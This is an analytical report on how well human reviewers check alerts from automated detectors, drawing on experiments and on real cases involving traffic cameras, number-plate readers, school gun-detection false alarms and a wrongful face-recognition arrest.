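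Very short looks cause errors even with good pictures. In an experiment described by Hua and colleagues, people matched faces with about 60% accuracy after a fifth of a second and nearly 90% after two seconds, and unlimited time brought no further gain. On harder photographs, both novices and professional examiners did better with 30 seconds than with two. A reviewer might therefore need less than a second for a clear frame and much longer for a grainy one, so the average time per frame can't show whether reviewers have enough time.

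### Over the course of a shift

In Fysh and Bindemann's first experiment, students also accepted more matches as the session went on. Between the first and last fifths of the test, the share they accepted rose from 66% to 81% for true matches and from 26% to 47% for false ones. Their acceptance of a match therefore multiplied the odds that it was true by about 2.5 at the start, but by only 1.7 at the end.

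Ordinary tiredness probably doesn't explain this. At the speed most students worked, the test would have lasted about a quarter of an hour, and their sensitivity did not clearly decline. They may have learned that nearly all the pairs matched. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Fysh and Bindemann cite an earlier experiment in which people increasingly answered "match" even though half of the pairs showed different people.

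European rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, but evidence suggests that trained airport staff can keep up their performance for longer. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a laboratory test in which professional screeners worked for an hour. They maintained their performance with or without ten-minute breaks, although their tendency to answer yes or no shifted.

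A four-month study at a European airport used inserted test images to measure how well screeners detected targets. Screeners found fewer targets as a session went on, but only when they had many images to inspect per minute. High volume and long sessions may therefore do more harm together than separately. Buser concludes that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. The result may not apply to a night shift of many hours with long gaps between alerts.

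Attention can also drift when little happens. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to this drift. A reviewer is partly protected because an alert can stay on the screen until someone answers it, whereas an event on live video may end before the operator's attention returns.

### What extra time can fix

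More time helps only while the image still has something to reveal. Psychologists often describe the benefit with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

d′ after t seconds = D × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

D is the highest sensitivity the image allows, and τ sets how quickly the viewer approaches it. Suppose that τ is one second, and that D is 3 for a clear frame and 1 for a dark one. If the reviewer leans towards neither yes nor no, the false-confirmation rates are:

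| Viewing time | Clear frame | Dark frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17% | 38% |
| 4 seconds | 7% | 31% |
| No limit | 7% | 31% |

The values are invented, and a real reviewer may take longer to reach the limit on a dark frame. But more time would never bring the error rate for the dark frame down to the rate for the clear one. In the DHS video tests, replay also did not help significantly with dark or distant objects.

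A second look at the same image can help separate errors of haste from other errors. A reviewer who rejected a gun alert by pressing the button too soon will probably correct the mistake on an unhurried second look, as many of Fleck and Mitroff's participants did. If the image lacks the necessary detail, the reviewer may repeat the wrong answer or change it by guessing.

Some errors repeat. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. With one kind of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, almost twice the 6.8% expected by chance. A repeated miss may mean that the image lacks detail, but a reviewer with a very strict criterion would also reject the same faint gun twice. To tell these causes apart, someone would have to show the reviewer a sharper picture of the same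 object. If the reviewer then recognises the gun, the original image probably lacked detail.

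## What do the records of working systems show?

Records from working systems show that reviewers reject many false alarms, but they rarely show how many reviewers mistakenly confirm. Road cameras provide some of the most detailed records, because disputed fines and traffic stops lead to appeals and official inquiries. None of these records reports results separately for clear and poor images. Cameras built to photograph number plates or the inside of a car probably produce better pictures than ordinary surveillance cameras, so reviewers may do worse with dark or distant scenes.

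### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

In Queensland, software looks for drivers using phones and for people in the front seats without seatbelts. Staff at the company that runs the cameras check every image the software flags, and two people at the state's revenue office check whatever the company passes on. The Queensland Audit Office gives these rounded counts for 2024:

| Who decides | Received | Passed on or fined | Removed |
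|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 208.4 million | 2.7 million | 98.7% |
| Company staff | 2.7 million | 137,000 | 95% |
| Revenue office | 137,000 | 114,000 | 17% |

The percentages are approximate because the software can assess the same photo twice, once for a phone and once for a seatbelt. The revenue office may also have dropped some of its 23,000 cases for legal or administrative reasons.

Human review makes a large difference. If the state had fined a driver for every flagged assessment, it would have issued more than twenty times as many fines. But the 95% doesn't measure the reviewers' skill, because a detector set to flag many images will produce many false alarms that are easy to reject. The auditors explain that sending many images to the company's staff lets people check more of the software's decisions while the developers improve it.

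The two groups of reviewers also see very different proportions of true and false detections. About one in 20 of the company's cases goes further, whereas the revenue office confirms five in six of the cases it reviews. If prevalence affects these reviewers as it affects people in experiments, the company's staff will lean towards rejecting doubtful images and the revenue office's towards confirming them. The second check may therefore be weaker than it looks, even though two people do it.

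The counts are compatible with very different numbers of wrong fines. If 1% of the fines were wrong, reviewers would have confirmed 1,140 of roughly 2.6 million false alarms, a false-confirmation rate of 0.04%. If 10% were wrong, the rate would be 0.4%. When nearly all alerts are false, reviewers can reject more than 99% of the false ones and still produce a troubling number of wrong fines.

The counts also don't show how many offences the software filtered out. If one in 10,000 of the 205.7 million discarded assessments was a real offence, the software missed about 20,600 offences, equal to 18% of the fines issued.

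The transport department runs weekly audits to check that the software's results agree with people's, but the auditors' only statistics on accuracy are the counts at each stage. In *Question on Notice No. 81* (Berkman and Mickelberg, 2025), Berkman, a member of the state parliament, asked for the software's false positive and false negative rates and the share of fines that drivers had contested successfully. Mickelberg, the transport minister, gave no figures and referred questions about seatbelt enforcement to the treasurer.

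In a widely reported error, the same program wrongly gave 1,842 drivers double penalty points for seatbelt offences between November 2021 and August 2023, and 121 of them had their licences suspended. Information Age quotes the minister at the time as saying that the cameras had recorded every offence correctly and that the fault lay only in how the system applied the points rule. The error did not come from misread images, so even perfect review of the photographs would not have prevented it.

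### Misread number plates in Roseville

Police in Roseville, California, use Flock Safety cameras to read the number plates of passing cars. Software compares each plate with a "hotlist" of plates linked to stolen vehicles and serious crimes, and sends an alert when it finds a match. The Roseville Police Department examined 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles and found that 1,011 (71%) were misreads. The alerts date from 2023 and 2024, according to the Davis Vanguard, a Californian news site.

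The 71% is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of all plates that the cameras misread. Suppose a million cars pass, 100 of them are wanted, and the software reads all 100 correctly. If it misreads 5% of the other plates, and one misread in 200 produces a number on the hotlist, there would be about 250 false alerts. Then 71% of the 350 alerts would be wrong, even though the software reads 95% of plates correctly.

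Roseville's rules require several checks before a stop. A dispatcher compares the photographed plate with the number on the hotlist and asks the agency that listed it whether the car is still wanted. Officers then look for the car, read the plate on it and repeat the number to the dispatcher. They can stop the car only after the department has confirmed an active criminal violation.

The department reports that none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest, which is compatible with a true rate of wrong stops of up to about 0.3% of misreads. This is a good result for the whole procedure, but it doesn't show how well dispatchers judged the photographs. They could have accepted many misreads that officers later corrected at the roadside, and in other cases officers may never have found the car. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) describes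 a case in Arkansas in which a misread led to a stop at gunpoint.

Flock replied that Roseville's cameras were not typical. The city captures only the rear of each car to avoid photographing drivers' faces. Flock also said the cameras were older models, mounted higher and farther from traffic than it usually recommends. The company says its cameras read more than 96% of plate characters correctly under optimal conditions.

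Even if the software read 96% of characters correctly, it would read all seven characters of a standard Californian plate correctly only 75% of the time (0.96⁷), assuming errors fell at random. Errors probably cluster on the worst images, as they did when people read plates in compressed CCTV video, so the real figure for whole plates should be higher.

Flock's explanation is plausible, since a more distant camera puts fewer pixels on each character, but it may not account for every error. In one week of April 2025, 16 of 17 flagged plates were wrong, and a police supervisor complained that the software had confused characters that looked nothing alike. Flock says performance has improved greatly since 2024. Roseville has not confirmed this, because its data for 2025 and 2026 are incomplete.

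### Why a plate is easier to check than an object

A dispatcher checking a license plate alert can compare the picture with the hotlist number and reject the alert over one clear difference. Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* discusses a case in which the list contained "34 DTM" and the camera flagged a car with the plate "34 10 DTM". Anyone who compared the two would have seen the extra digits. By contrast, no single feature separates every gun from every phone.

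Officers can also drive up to a car and read its plate from a few metres away, without relying on the original picture. But a person seen on camera with a dark object may have put it away or left before anyone arrives.

The comparison becomes harder when a character is blurred. In Roseville, the software misread a "9" on one man's plate as an "8" and flagged his car at least six times, even after he agreed to remove a plate cover that officials thought might be the cause. A dispatcher who already has the listed number may also read an unclear character as the expected one. The experiments on expectation suggest this risk, though none tested number plates.

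A correct comparison can still produce a wrong result if the list is out of date. Los Angeles police accepted 161 alerts as accurate plate matches in August and September 2025, but investigations later found that the cars were not stolen, according to an inspector general's report quoted in 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. In many cases the plate had stayed on the list after the owner recovered the car. The headline says that police pulled over the drivers, but the quoted passage does not. Checking the photographs more carefully would not have revealed these mistakes. Roseville's call to the agency that listed the plate could have caught them, if that agency's own records were up to date.

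### When there are too many alerts to check

Roseville could check every alert because it received only about two a day. Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts* reports that Flock's cameras in nearby Oakland produced more than 1.09 million hotlist alerts in 2025, including over 620,000 for stolen vehicles or plates. Oakland received more of these stolen-vehicle alerts on an average day than Roseville examined from a two-year period.

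If a full check took five minutes, the stolen-vehicle alerts alone would fill about 18 eight-hour shifts a day. The real workload could be smaller, because one car can set off many alerts as it passes different cameras. Oakland police still left some of the stolen-vehicle alerts switched off. Alerts that nobody receives can't be recorded as confirmed or rejected, so statistics on the remaining alerts could look good while many real matches go unexamined.

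### Athens and the empty seats

In the spring of 2026, Greece tested eight cameras in the Athens region intended to detect offences such as phone use, missing seatbelts and running red lights. Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* reports that the software mistook vaping devices for phones, failed to detect seatbelts against dark shirts and flagged passengers who did not exist.

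The software seems to have made these mistakes, but the claim that drivers were fined for empty seats is doubtful. In a written answer to parliament in June 2026, the Greek Ministry of Citizen Protection acknowledged errors with vaping devices and empty seats. It said that a police officer must examine every case, that the system cannot issue a ticket without an officer's action, and that officers reject such errors before any penalty. By the ministry's account, the empty seats were false alarms that reviewers caught.

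Leaked figures on the trial show how easily a rejection rate can mislead. The cameras had recorded about 13,000 cases, of which police had reviewed 5,500 and confirmed 400. These numbers produce three very different confirmation rates:

| Confirmed cases as a share of | Rate | What the rate includes |
|---|---|---|
| All 13,000 recorded cases | 3% | 7,500 cases nobody had reviewed |
| The 5,500 reviewed cases | 7% | 3,800 speeding cases rejected for legal reasons |
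| The other 1,700 reviewed cases | 24% | Cases that officers judged on the images |

Police rejected the 3,800 speeding cases because Greek law does not allow fines based on a car's average speed between two points. The remaining 1,300 rejections mostly concerned phones and seatbelts. Only the last row is therefore of much use as evidence about the images. In that row, officers appear to have rejected about three-quarters of the alerts they judged by eye.

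The leaked numbers are hard to reconcile with the official ones. The ministry says that by 29 May officers had confirmed 7,272 violations, covered by 2,453 tickets, from 32,830 files. Dividing violations by files does not give a confirmation rate, because the files are photographs and videos, and one case can have several files. To Vima reported an official count of 13,705 "violations" in the first month. That must be what the cameras recorded, because officers had confirmed only about half as many a month later.

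The ministry also says that the process produces no wrong tickets. Drivers objected to 420 of the 2,453 tickets, and the authorities accepted 52 of the objections, mostly because of medical emergencies. In those cases the camera and the officer may both have read the image correctly. The low number of accepted objections is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the other tickets were right, because many drivers pay without objecting.

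### Disputed fines in Western Australia

Western Australia has withdrawn thousands of seatbelt fines even though people had reviewed the images behind them. Software discards images in which it finds no offence. At least two independent people review every image it flags before the state issues a fine, according to the Western Australian Government's *Safety cameras*. An earlier government page described three human reviews.

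The state issued more than 53,000 seatbelt fines in the first six months after it began fining drivers in October 2025. Bunch reports in *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* that drivers appealed against 3,381 of them and the transport department withdrew about 2,050. The department therefore withdrew about 60% of the fines that drivers appealed, but less than 4% of all the fines issued.

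Neither percentage is the reviewers' error rate. Drivers with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the 60% can't apply to everyone fined. The 4% leaves out wrongly fined drivers who paid. It also includes fines that the department withdrew for reasons unrelated to the image, such as when a driver received several for the same offence on one day.

Many of the disputed fines concerned passengers, especially children who had moved the seatbelt strap under an arm or behind their back. *Hàng nghìn tài xế bị camera AI phạt oan* (Lam, 2026) describes a disability support worker who faced losing a driving licence because a passenger with a neurological disorder was not wearing a seatbelt properly. The department cancelled three of the worker's four fines after more than two months. The reviewers may have read those images correctly, and the department may have decided on appeal that punishing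 the driver was unfair.

The low withdrawal rate doesn't show that most people accept they did wrong, although an official quoted by Lam interpreted it that way. An appeal takes weeks and requires the driver to gather evidence, so some people will pay a fine they believe is mistaken.

Court cases could provide a stricter test of human verification, but the details are missing. Freeman (2026), in *AI Camera Fines Dropped*, says that police prosecutors abandoned hundreds of camera cases because they saw no reasonable prospect of a conviction. Freeman is the opposition's spokesperson on road safety and has a political interest in publicizing the program's failures. The minister declined to say how many cases prosecutors had dropped or why, so weak images are only one possible explanation.

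Some fines for phone use may be clearer examples of reviewers accepting a lookalike. In WhichCar's *Drivers urged to challenge AI camera fines as accuracy concerns grow*, the traffic lawyer Avinash Singh says cameras have flagged wallets, glasses cases and battery packs as phones. If these drivers were fined, human reviewers must have confirmed the mistakes. But Singh's firm earns money from such disputes and gives no count of these cases.

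Police can also withdraw many fines for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In November 2026, South Australian police withdrew 8,383 speeding fines because officers had not tested the cameras at the time required by the Australian standard. HeadTopics' *SA Police withdraw 8,383 mobile speed camera fines worth $4.7 million* quotes a police commander as saying the recorded speeds were accurate.

### What an operator would have to publish

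Counts of alerts and fines cannot show how often reviewers are right. For that, an operator would have to check some of the decisions again, using better evidence where possible, and publish the results:

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed, left waiting or switched off | How many alerts a person really checks |
| Rejections at each stage, with reasons | How many alerts failed because of the image |
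| Errors in a random sample of confirmed alerts | How many false alarms reviewers confirm |
| Real targets in a random sample of rejected alerts | How many true alerts reviewers discard |
| Real targets in a random sample of unflagged images | How many targets the detector misses |
| Successful appeals, with reasons | Which errors surface later |

Operators would need to split each figure by image quality. In *Σοβαρά ερωτήματα αξιοπιστίας και θεσμικής λειτουργίας των “έξυπνων” καμερών τροχαίας*, Moulkiotis (2026) asked Greek ministers for several of these figures, including the number of rejected recordings for each type of offence and the reasons for rejection.

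Even small samples can be useful. If Queensland rechecked 1,000 randomly chosen fines from 2024 and found 20 wrong ones, the error rate would be 2%, give or take about one percentage point, or about 2,300 wrong fines in the year. If it also rechecked 1,000 of the alerts that the company's staff rejected and found five real offences, the staff would have discarded about 13,000 offences in the year, though with so few examples the true number could be from 4,000 to 30,000.

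Unflagged images are harder to sample. If only one in 10,000 contains an offence, an auditor would have to examine about 30,000 to find three. Western Australia permanently deletes these images, so it would have to keep a random sample, which would somewhat reduce privacy. Test drives would avoid both problems. Staff could pass the cameras themselves, as in the police tests of facial recognition. They could hold phones, wallets or nothing, and compare the fines with what each driver held.

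## How can a reviewer's confirmation create false reassurance?

A confirmation creates false reassurance when people treat it as stronger evidence than it is. A police officer who hears that software detected a gun and that a trained person confirmed it may think there are two independent reasons to expect a gun. Often both judgments are based on the same unclear image.

### From a doubtful picture to a forceful response

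False reassurance can build up through steps that each seem reasonable:

1. The reviewer gets the same picture as the detector, with the same detail missing.
2. The picture does not settle the question, so the reviewer gives weight to the alert.
3. The reviewer presses a button or says yes, which passes on the answer but not the doubt.
4. The next person counts the software and the reviewer as independent sources.
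5. That person acts with more force than the picture justifies, for example by drawing a gun before asking a question.

Suppose a reviewer gives one picture a 95% chance of showing a gun, another 60% and a third 25%, and sends all three to the police because ignoring a gun could be fatal. Even if the reviewer's estimates are exactly right, on average only 60% of such alerts will show a gun. The officers who receive the third alert can't tell it from the first, because both are marked "confirmed".

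A reviewer who confirms a gun from a shapeless blur gives false reassurance even if the object really is a gun. In that case, nobody is likely to investigate the confirmation, because it turned out to be right. A reviewer can also be wrong about an object without giving false reassurance. If the reviewer tells the police that it has about a one in four chance of being a gun, and it turns out to be a phone, the reviewer has not misled them.

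Experiments with faces, radar images and mammograms show that alerts influence reviewers. They did not test the people who receive a reviewer's answer, so the evidence for what happens after a review comes mainly from individual cases.

### A clarinet in a Florida school

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes alerted police to a suspected gunman at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) quotes the police report, which describes a man in camouflage with a "suspected weapon" held "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The school went into lockdown. An officer searched classrooms but found no gunman and heard no disturbance.

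Dispatchers then told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument. In the band room, where students were hiding, the officer found a student with a clarinet who had worn a military costume to school for a Christmas-themed dress-up day. The costume included a tactical vest, according to WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*.

ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told the Post that the student appeared to be aiming the clarinet at a door and strongly resembled a shooter. Neither news report describes the picture as dark or blurred, so the case shows the effect of a lookalike more clearly than that of poor image quality. The student's posture and clothing made the picture much more alarming. Camouflage and a tactical vest are a warning sign on an ordinary school day but much less so on a dress-up day, and an analyst at the company's headquarters may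 not have known it was one.

The two reports differ on how dispatchers learned of the mistake. The Post says someone looked more closely at the picture ZeroEyes had flagged, while WKMG says the correction came from a further review of the school's cameras. If a closer look at the original picture was enough, the analyst could have recognised the instrument too, but if other footage was needed, the picture may not have shown enough to identify it.

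Alaimo of ZeroEyes said, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," and added that sending the police was better than not sending them. The school district's superintendent also told a parent that the system had worked as intended. This defence makes sense if the analyst's job was to decide whether police should come, but the analyst was wrong if the job was to say whether the object was a gun.

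Alaimo also said that school and police officials want an alert even if there is only "a fraction of a doubt". Yet ZeroEyes tells clients that any alert it passes on indicates a real threat. An officer who believes that claim will expect far more certainty than the standard Alaimo described provides. The word "suspected" in the police report expressed some doubt, but the officer wrote the report afterwards, so it does not show exactly what responders heard on the way.

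One parent defended the system to WKMG by pointing out that a professional had thought the event serious enough for a lockdown. The professional based that decision on the picture of the clarinet, so it is not separate evidence that the school was in danger.

Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told the Post that human review does not remove this problem. He said reviewers will tend to call an object a weapon when they get a computer alert that there is a gun and that seconds may matter. David Riedman, who founded a database of school shootings, said companies market these unproven systems as offering a lot of certainty. Riedman worked briefly for ZeroEyes in 2023 before he was terminated.

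### Is it right to send every doubtful alert?

The argument for sending doubtful alerts is strong. Let p be the chance that an alert shows a real gun, M the harm from rejecting a real one, and F the harm from sending police to a false one. Sending the alert does less harm on average when:

p > F / (F + M)

If rejecting a real gun is 1,000 times as harmful as a false dispatch, the reviewer should send any alert with more than about a 0.1% chance of being real, which makes Alaimo's "fraction of a doubt" a sensible standard.

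But the average harm from rejecting a real gun (M) is smaller than the harm of a school shooting, because most people seen on camera with guns are not about to shoot, and an early warning does not prevent every death. Suppose one flagged gun in 50 leads to a shooting, and a prompt alert would prevent the harm in half of those cases. M is then a hundredth of the harm of a shooting. The ratio of 1,000 would still hold if a shooting were 100,000 times as harmful as a false dispatch, and many people would accept that figure.

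The harm from a false dispatch depends partly on what officers are told. If they expect to find a gunman, they may point their weapons at a child. If the word "confirmed" makes a false dispatch ten times as harmful, the threshold for dispatch rises from 0.1% to about 1%. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network told the Post that false reports also risk "alarm fatigue". If police take later alerts less seriously, each false dispatch also makes true ones less useful.

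Sending every doubtful alert also can't help with guns the detector never flags. In January 2025, a student killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville. The Post cites a CNN report that the school's detection system missed the gun because the student was too far from the cameras.

A low threshold may be the safest policy even if most of the resulting alerts to police are false. The message to police therefore has to separate the decision to send help from the claim that there is a gun.

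A useful message would include what the reviewer could and could not see, and where the information came from. For the clarinet, it might have read: "This alert came from a camera, not a witness. The picture shows a person in camouflage holding a long dark object like a rifle. We can't make out a trigger. We have checked one picture and no other camera." If there were records of similar alerts, the message could also include how many had turned out to be real.

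Police could drive to the school just as quickly after such a message, and the school could still lock its doors. But officers might ignore the warning if every alert were equally cautious, so the wording would have to depend on the picture. A clear view of a rifle would need a different message from a dark shape in someone's hand.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Two months before the Florida lockdown, police detained students at gunpoint over a packet of Doritos at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after school safety staff had cancelled the alert. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except for the dispatch time, which comes from the students' later lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

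| Time on 20 October 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The detection company Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison officer cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

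Two groups of people reviewed the alert, and the first, Omnilert's own monitoring team, wrongly verified the picture before sending it to the district, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting (the alert came about 40 minutes after sunset), the colours on the chip packet and the way the student, Taki Allen, was holding it. The spokesperson said that the object still looked like a gun to most people, even those who knew it wasn't one. Allen, whom police showed the picture, said that it looked like a bag of chips.

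The district's safety staff then corrected the mistake within about two minutes. They received a short video as well as the picture, which may have helped. People in the US Army's tests needed much less detail to identify a person from video than from a still.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why police came anyway. The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people had received the alert, 10 of them in the police department. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, then paused and enlarged the image. The investigators thought that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation, which arrived as another text. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

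The district says its central safety office decides whether to call the police, and that it sends alerts to school administrators, such as the principal, only to keep them informed. But the inspector general could not verify that administrators had attended training, because the district provided no attendance records. The report recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

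The principal told the school's police officer in a message that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica report. By the time the first officer arrived, the call was about a person with a weapon, with no sign of the principal's doubt or that the information came from a camera. The same words could have described a call from a witness who had seen a gun. At least some officers knew or soon learned the source, because one told the students that "AI is not the best", according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*.

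### What the students' lawsuit disputes

Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, the school system and the police in November 2026. In *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, Kelleher quotes their lawyer, Len Kamdang, who said people had "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". This describes Omnilert's monitoring team better than it describes the safety staff, who looked at the evidence and rejected the alert.

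The lawsuit describes the principal's actions more harshly than the inspector general does. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, another of the students' lawyers says that the principal overrode the cancellation, which suggests a deliberate choice. According to the inspector general's report, the principal said they had not seen the cancellation. No court has decided between the two accounts.

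The students also say that officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. Looking at it might have helped, since the safety staff had recognised the mistake, but officers expecting a gunman might have mistaken the packet for a gun, as Omnilert's team did. The cancellation was better evidence, and the system had sent it to everyone who received the alert, including the ten people in the police department. But the system did not withdraw the original picture, and the principal could still open and forward it more than ten minutes later.

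According to the complaint, the alert had a 90% confidence rating. But the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required anyone to notify the police. If Omnilert's team had verified all those alerts, as it did this one, a verified alert had less than a 1% chance of needing a police response, and recipients could not have known this from the confidence rating or the word "verified".

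The New Republic describes the other 99% as false positives, but an alert that needs no police response isn't always false. For example, the detector might correctly flag a gun carried by an on-duty police officer. The 99% figure therefore measures how often alerts needed no police response, which may differ from how often the software was wrong.

### A face match that a witness confirmed

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop in 2018, a crime he had not committed. Face recognition software had matched a grainy, poorly lit still from the shop's security video to an old driving licence photograph of him. Police had then shown six photographs, including one of Williams, to a security contractor for the shop, who picked him out.

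The contractor had seen only the video, not the theft itself. The identification therefore looked like a witness's but was a second comparison between the same poor footage and the licence photograph. Police held Williams for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face and told them it was not him.

The witness's choice also depended on the match in another way. Because face recognition picks out lookalikes, an innocent person it finds will probably resemble the thief more than the other five people in the set do. Suppose a witness would pick the real thief 70% of the time and a close lookalike 50% of the time. Picking the suspect then multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.4. Now suppose police had found the suspect in some other way, and an innocent suspect would look no more like the thief than the other five did. A witness who always picked someone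 would then choose an innocent suspect about one time in six, and picking the suspect would multiply the odds of guilt by 4.2.

A witness who saw the crime could compare the photographs with a memory of it, which is some separate evidence. But an innocent lookalike could still fool that witness, for the same reason that close lookalikes fooled Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result or on a photo line-up that directly followed one. The line-up rule matters because such a line-up can make a weak match look like two pieces of evidence.

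### Who takes the blame

Human review allows a company to say its detector worked even when the outcome was bad. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* quotes Omnilert as saying the system "operated as designed" and that the company's involvement ended once the alert was marked as resolved. The school superintendent at the time said the program was supposed to signal an alert so that people could check it. On this view, a false alarm hardly counts as a failure of the detector, because the people reviewing it are responsible for catching it.

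The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the person nearest to an automated system's failure can absorb the blame despite having had little control over it. A reviewer who confirms a false alarm from a dark frame has little control over the camera, the lighting, the detector's threshold or the seconds available.

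A fair judgement of a reviewer depends on what a competent person could have seen. In Baltimore County, three people quickly recognised the mistake, so Omnilert's team could perhaps have done the same with the video they had. In Florida, it depends on whether the original picture or other footage showed the clarinet. If a picture lacks the detail needed to tell a gun from another object, the reviewer can't be faulted for missing the difference but is wrong to claim certainty.

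Public records of the two cases assign the blame differently. The OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* lists a news headline in which an official attributes the Kenwood incident to human error, not the detector, but the OECD's own AI-generated description attributes it to a detector malfunction. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1312* uses an automatic classification that names AI as the cause of the Florida lockdown, although a ZeroEyes employee had reviewed the alert. These labels don't show where a doubtful image led to a confident message, or where a correct cancellation was missed.

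Some of the blame can also fall on people outside the review. After the lockdown, the Florida principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. The student had told police they didn't realize they were holding the clarinet in a way that would set off an alert. In Baltimore County, the defendants include the district's director of school safety, one of the three people who correctly cancelled the alert.

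Fear of blame can make confirmations less informative. A reviewer who rejects a real gun may have to answer for deaths, while ZeroEyes publicly defended an analyst's decision to send police when the object was a clarinet. Reviewers who expect to be blamed for missed guns but defended for false alarms will confirm more of the doubtful images. Companies face pressure over both kinds of error. Landymore reports in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* that, besides the Kenwood students' case, Omnilert faces a lawsuit from a survivor of a Tennessee school shooting in which its system failed to detect the attacker's handgun.

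### Why these cases do not give a rate

News reports can show how a reviewer's confirmation misleads people, but not how often this happens. A clarinet or a packet of Doritos mistaken for a gun makes a memorable story. A ten-minute school lockdown over an umbrella may never be reported, and neither will most of the alerts that reviewers correctly reject.

ZeroEyes told the Post that its system had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. The Post also mentions a 2023 lockdown in Clute, Texas, after a false ZeroEyes alert about a rifle. The Clute and Oviedo cases aren't enough to calculate what share of the alerts the company passed on were false, because there may be others that nobody reported. If these were the only two during a period with 1,000 real detections, the share would be about 0.2%. If there were another 998, it would be 50%.

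Known wrongful arrests are also an incomplete sample. Williams's case became public because he challenged the arrest and got legal help. An innocent person who accepts a plea deal may never learn that face recognition was involved, and the court record may show only that a witness identified them.

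## What makes human checking more reliable?

Most methods for reducing reviewers' errors change the review process, and only a few give reviewers more visual detail. Hiding the detector's result, adding a second reviewer or hiring better reviewers can remove some errors, but these methods don't restore detail missing from a dark or blurred image. Researchers have mostly tested them on clear images or on tasks without images.

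### Judging before seeing the verdict

Reviewers who commit to an answer before they see the detector's verdict can't base that answer on it. When reviewers check alerts, hiding the green box is not enough, because they know that software has flagged every picture. The operator would also have to mix in unflagged pictures from the same cameras, with an object marked in each. If half the pictures were fillers, reviewers would have twice as much work.

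For *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in 40 clear X-rays. Eleven of them saw the AI system's results at once. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis first and could then change it. For findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, the results were:

| Order of work | True flags confirmed | False flags confirmed | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
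| AI results shown at once | 89% | 41% | 2.2 |
| Own diagnosis first | 92% | 36% | 2.6 |

With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance. Borderline findings give clearer evidence. The system flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Near that threshold, a flag raised the chance that a radiologist reported the finding by 24 percentage points in the first group and 11 in the second.

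The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, including 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. This protected them from false flags, but they also made little use of correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. Judging first did not make them slower.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues found a similar benefit in a task without images (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 2024). In their first experiment, 150 people judged three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system that was wrong about the third. People were less accurate on that case if they saw the AI's assessment before giving a verdict than if they saw it afterward. This mainly shows the harm of seeing a wrong answer early, because the AI could not influence the verdicts of people who judged first.

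If people can change their answers, judging first doesn't stop a wrong verdict from misleading them. Everyone in Hua and colleagues' face experiment judged before seeing the verdict, and wrong verdicts still led them to abandon 138 correct answers. An alert system should therefore store the reviewer's first answer and pass it on with the final one.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most with mistakes that another person probably would not make. Suppose, as before, that each reviewer confirms 90% of real guns and 40% of false alarms, and that the operator calls the police only if two reviewers confirm a gun. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm 81% of the guns and 16% of the false alarms. Two confirmations would multiply the odds of a gun by 5.1, compared with 2.25 for one.

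Blur can hide the details that show an object isn't a gun. Now suppose this makes 35% of the false alarms look like guns to anyone, and each reviewer also misjudges about 8% of the rest. One reviewer still confirms 40% of the false alarms, but two now agree on 35% of them. The multiplier is only 2.3, and the second check discards another nine of every 100 real guns for almost no benefit.

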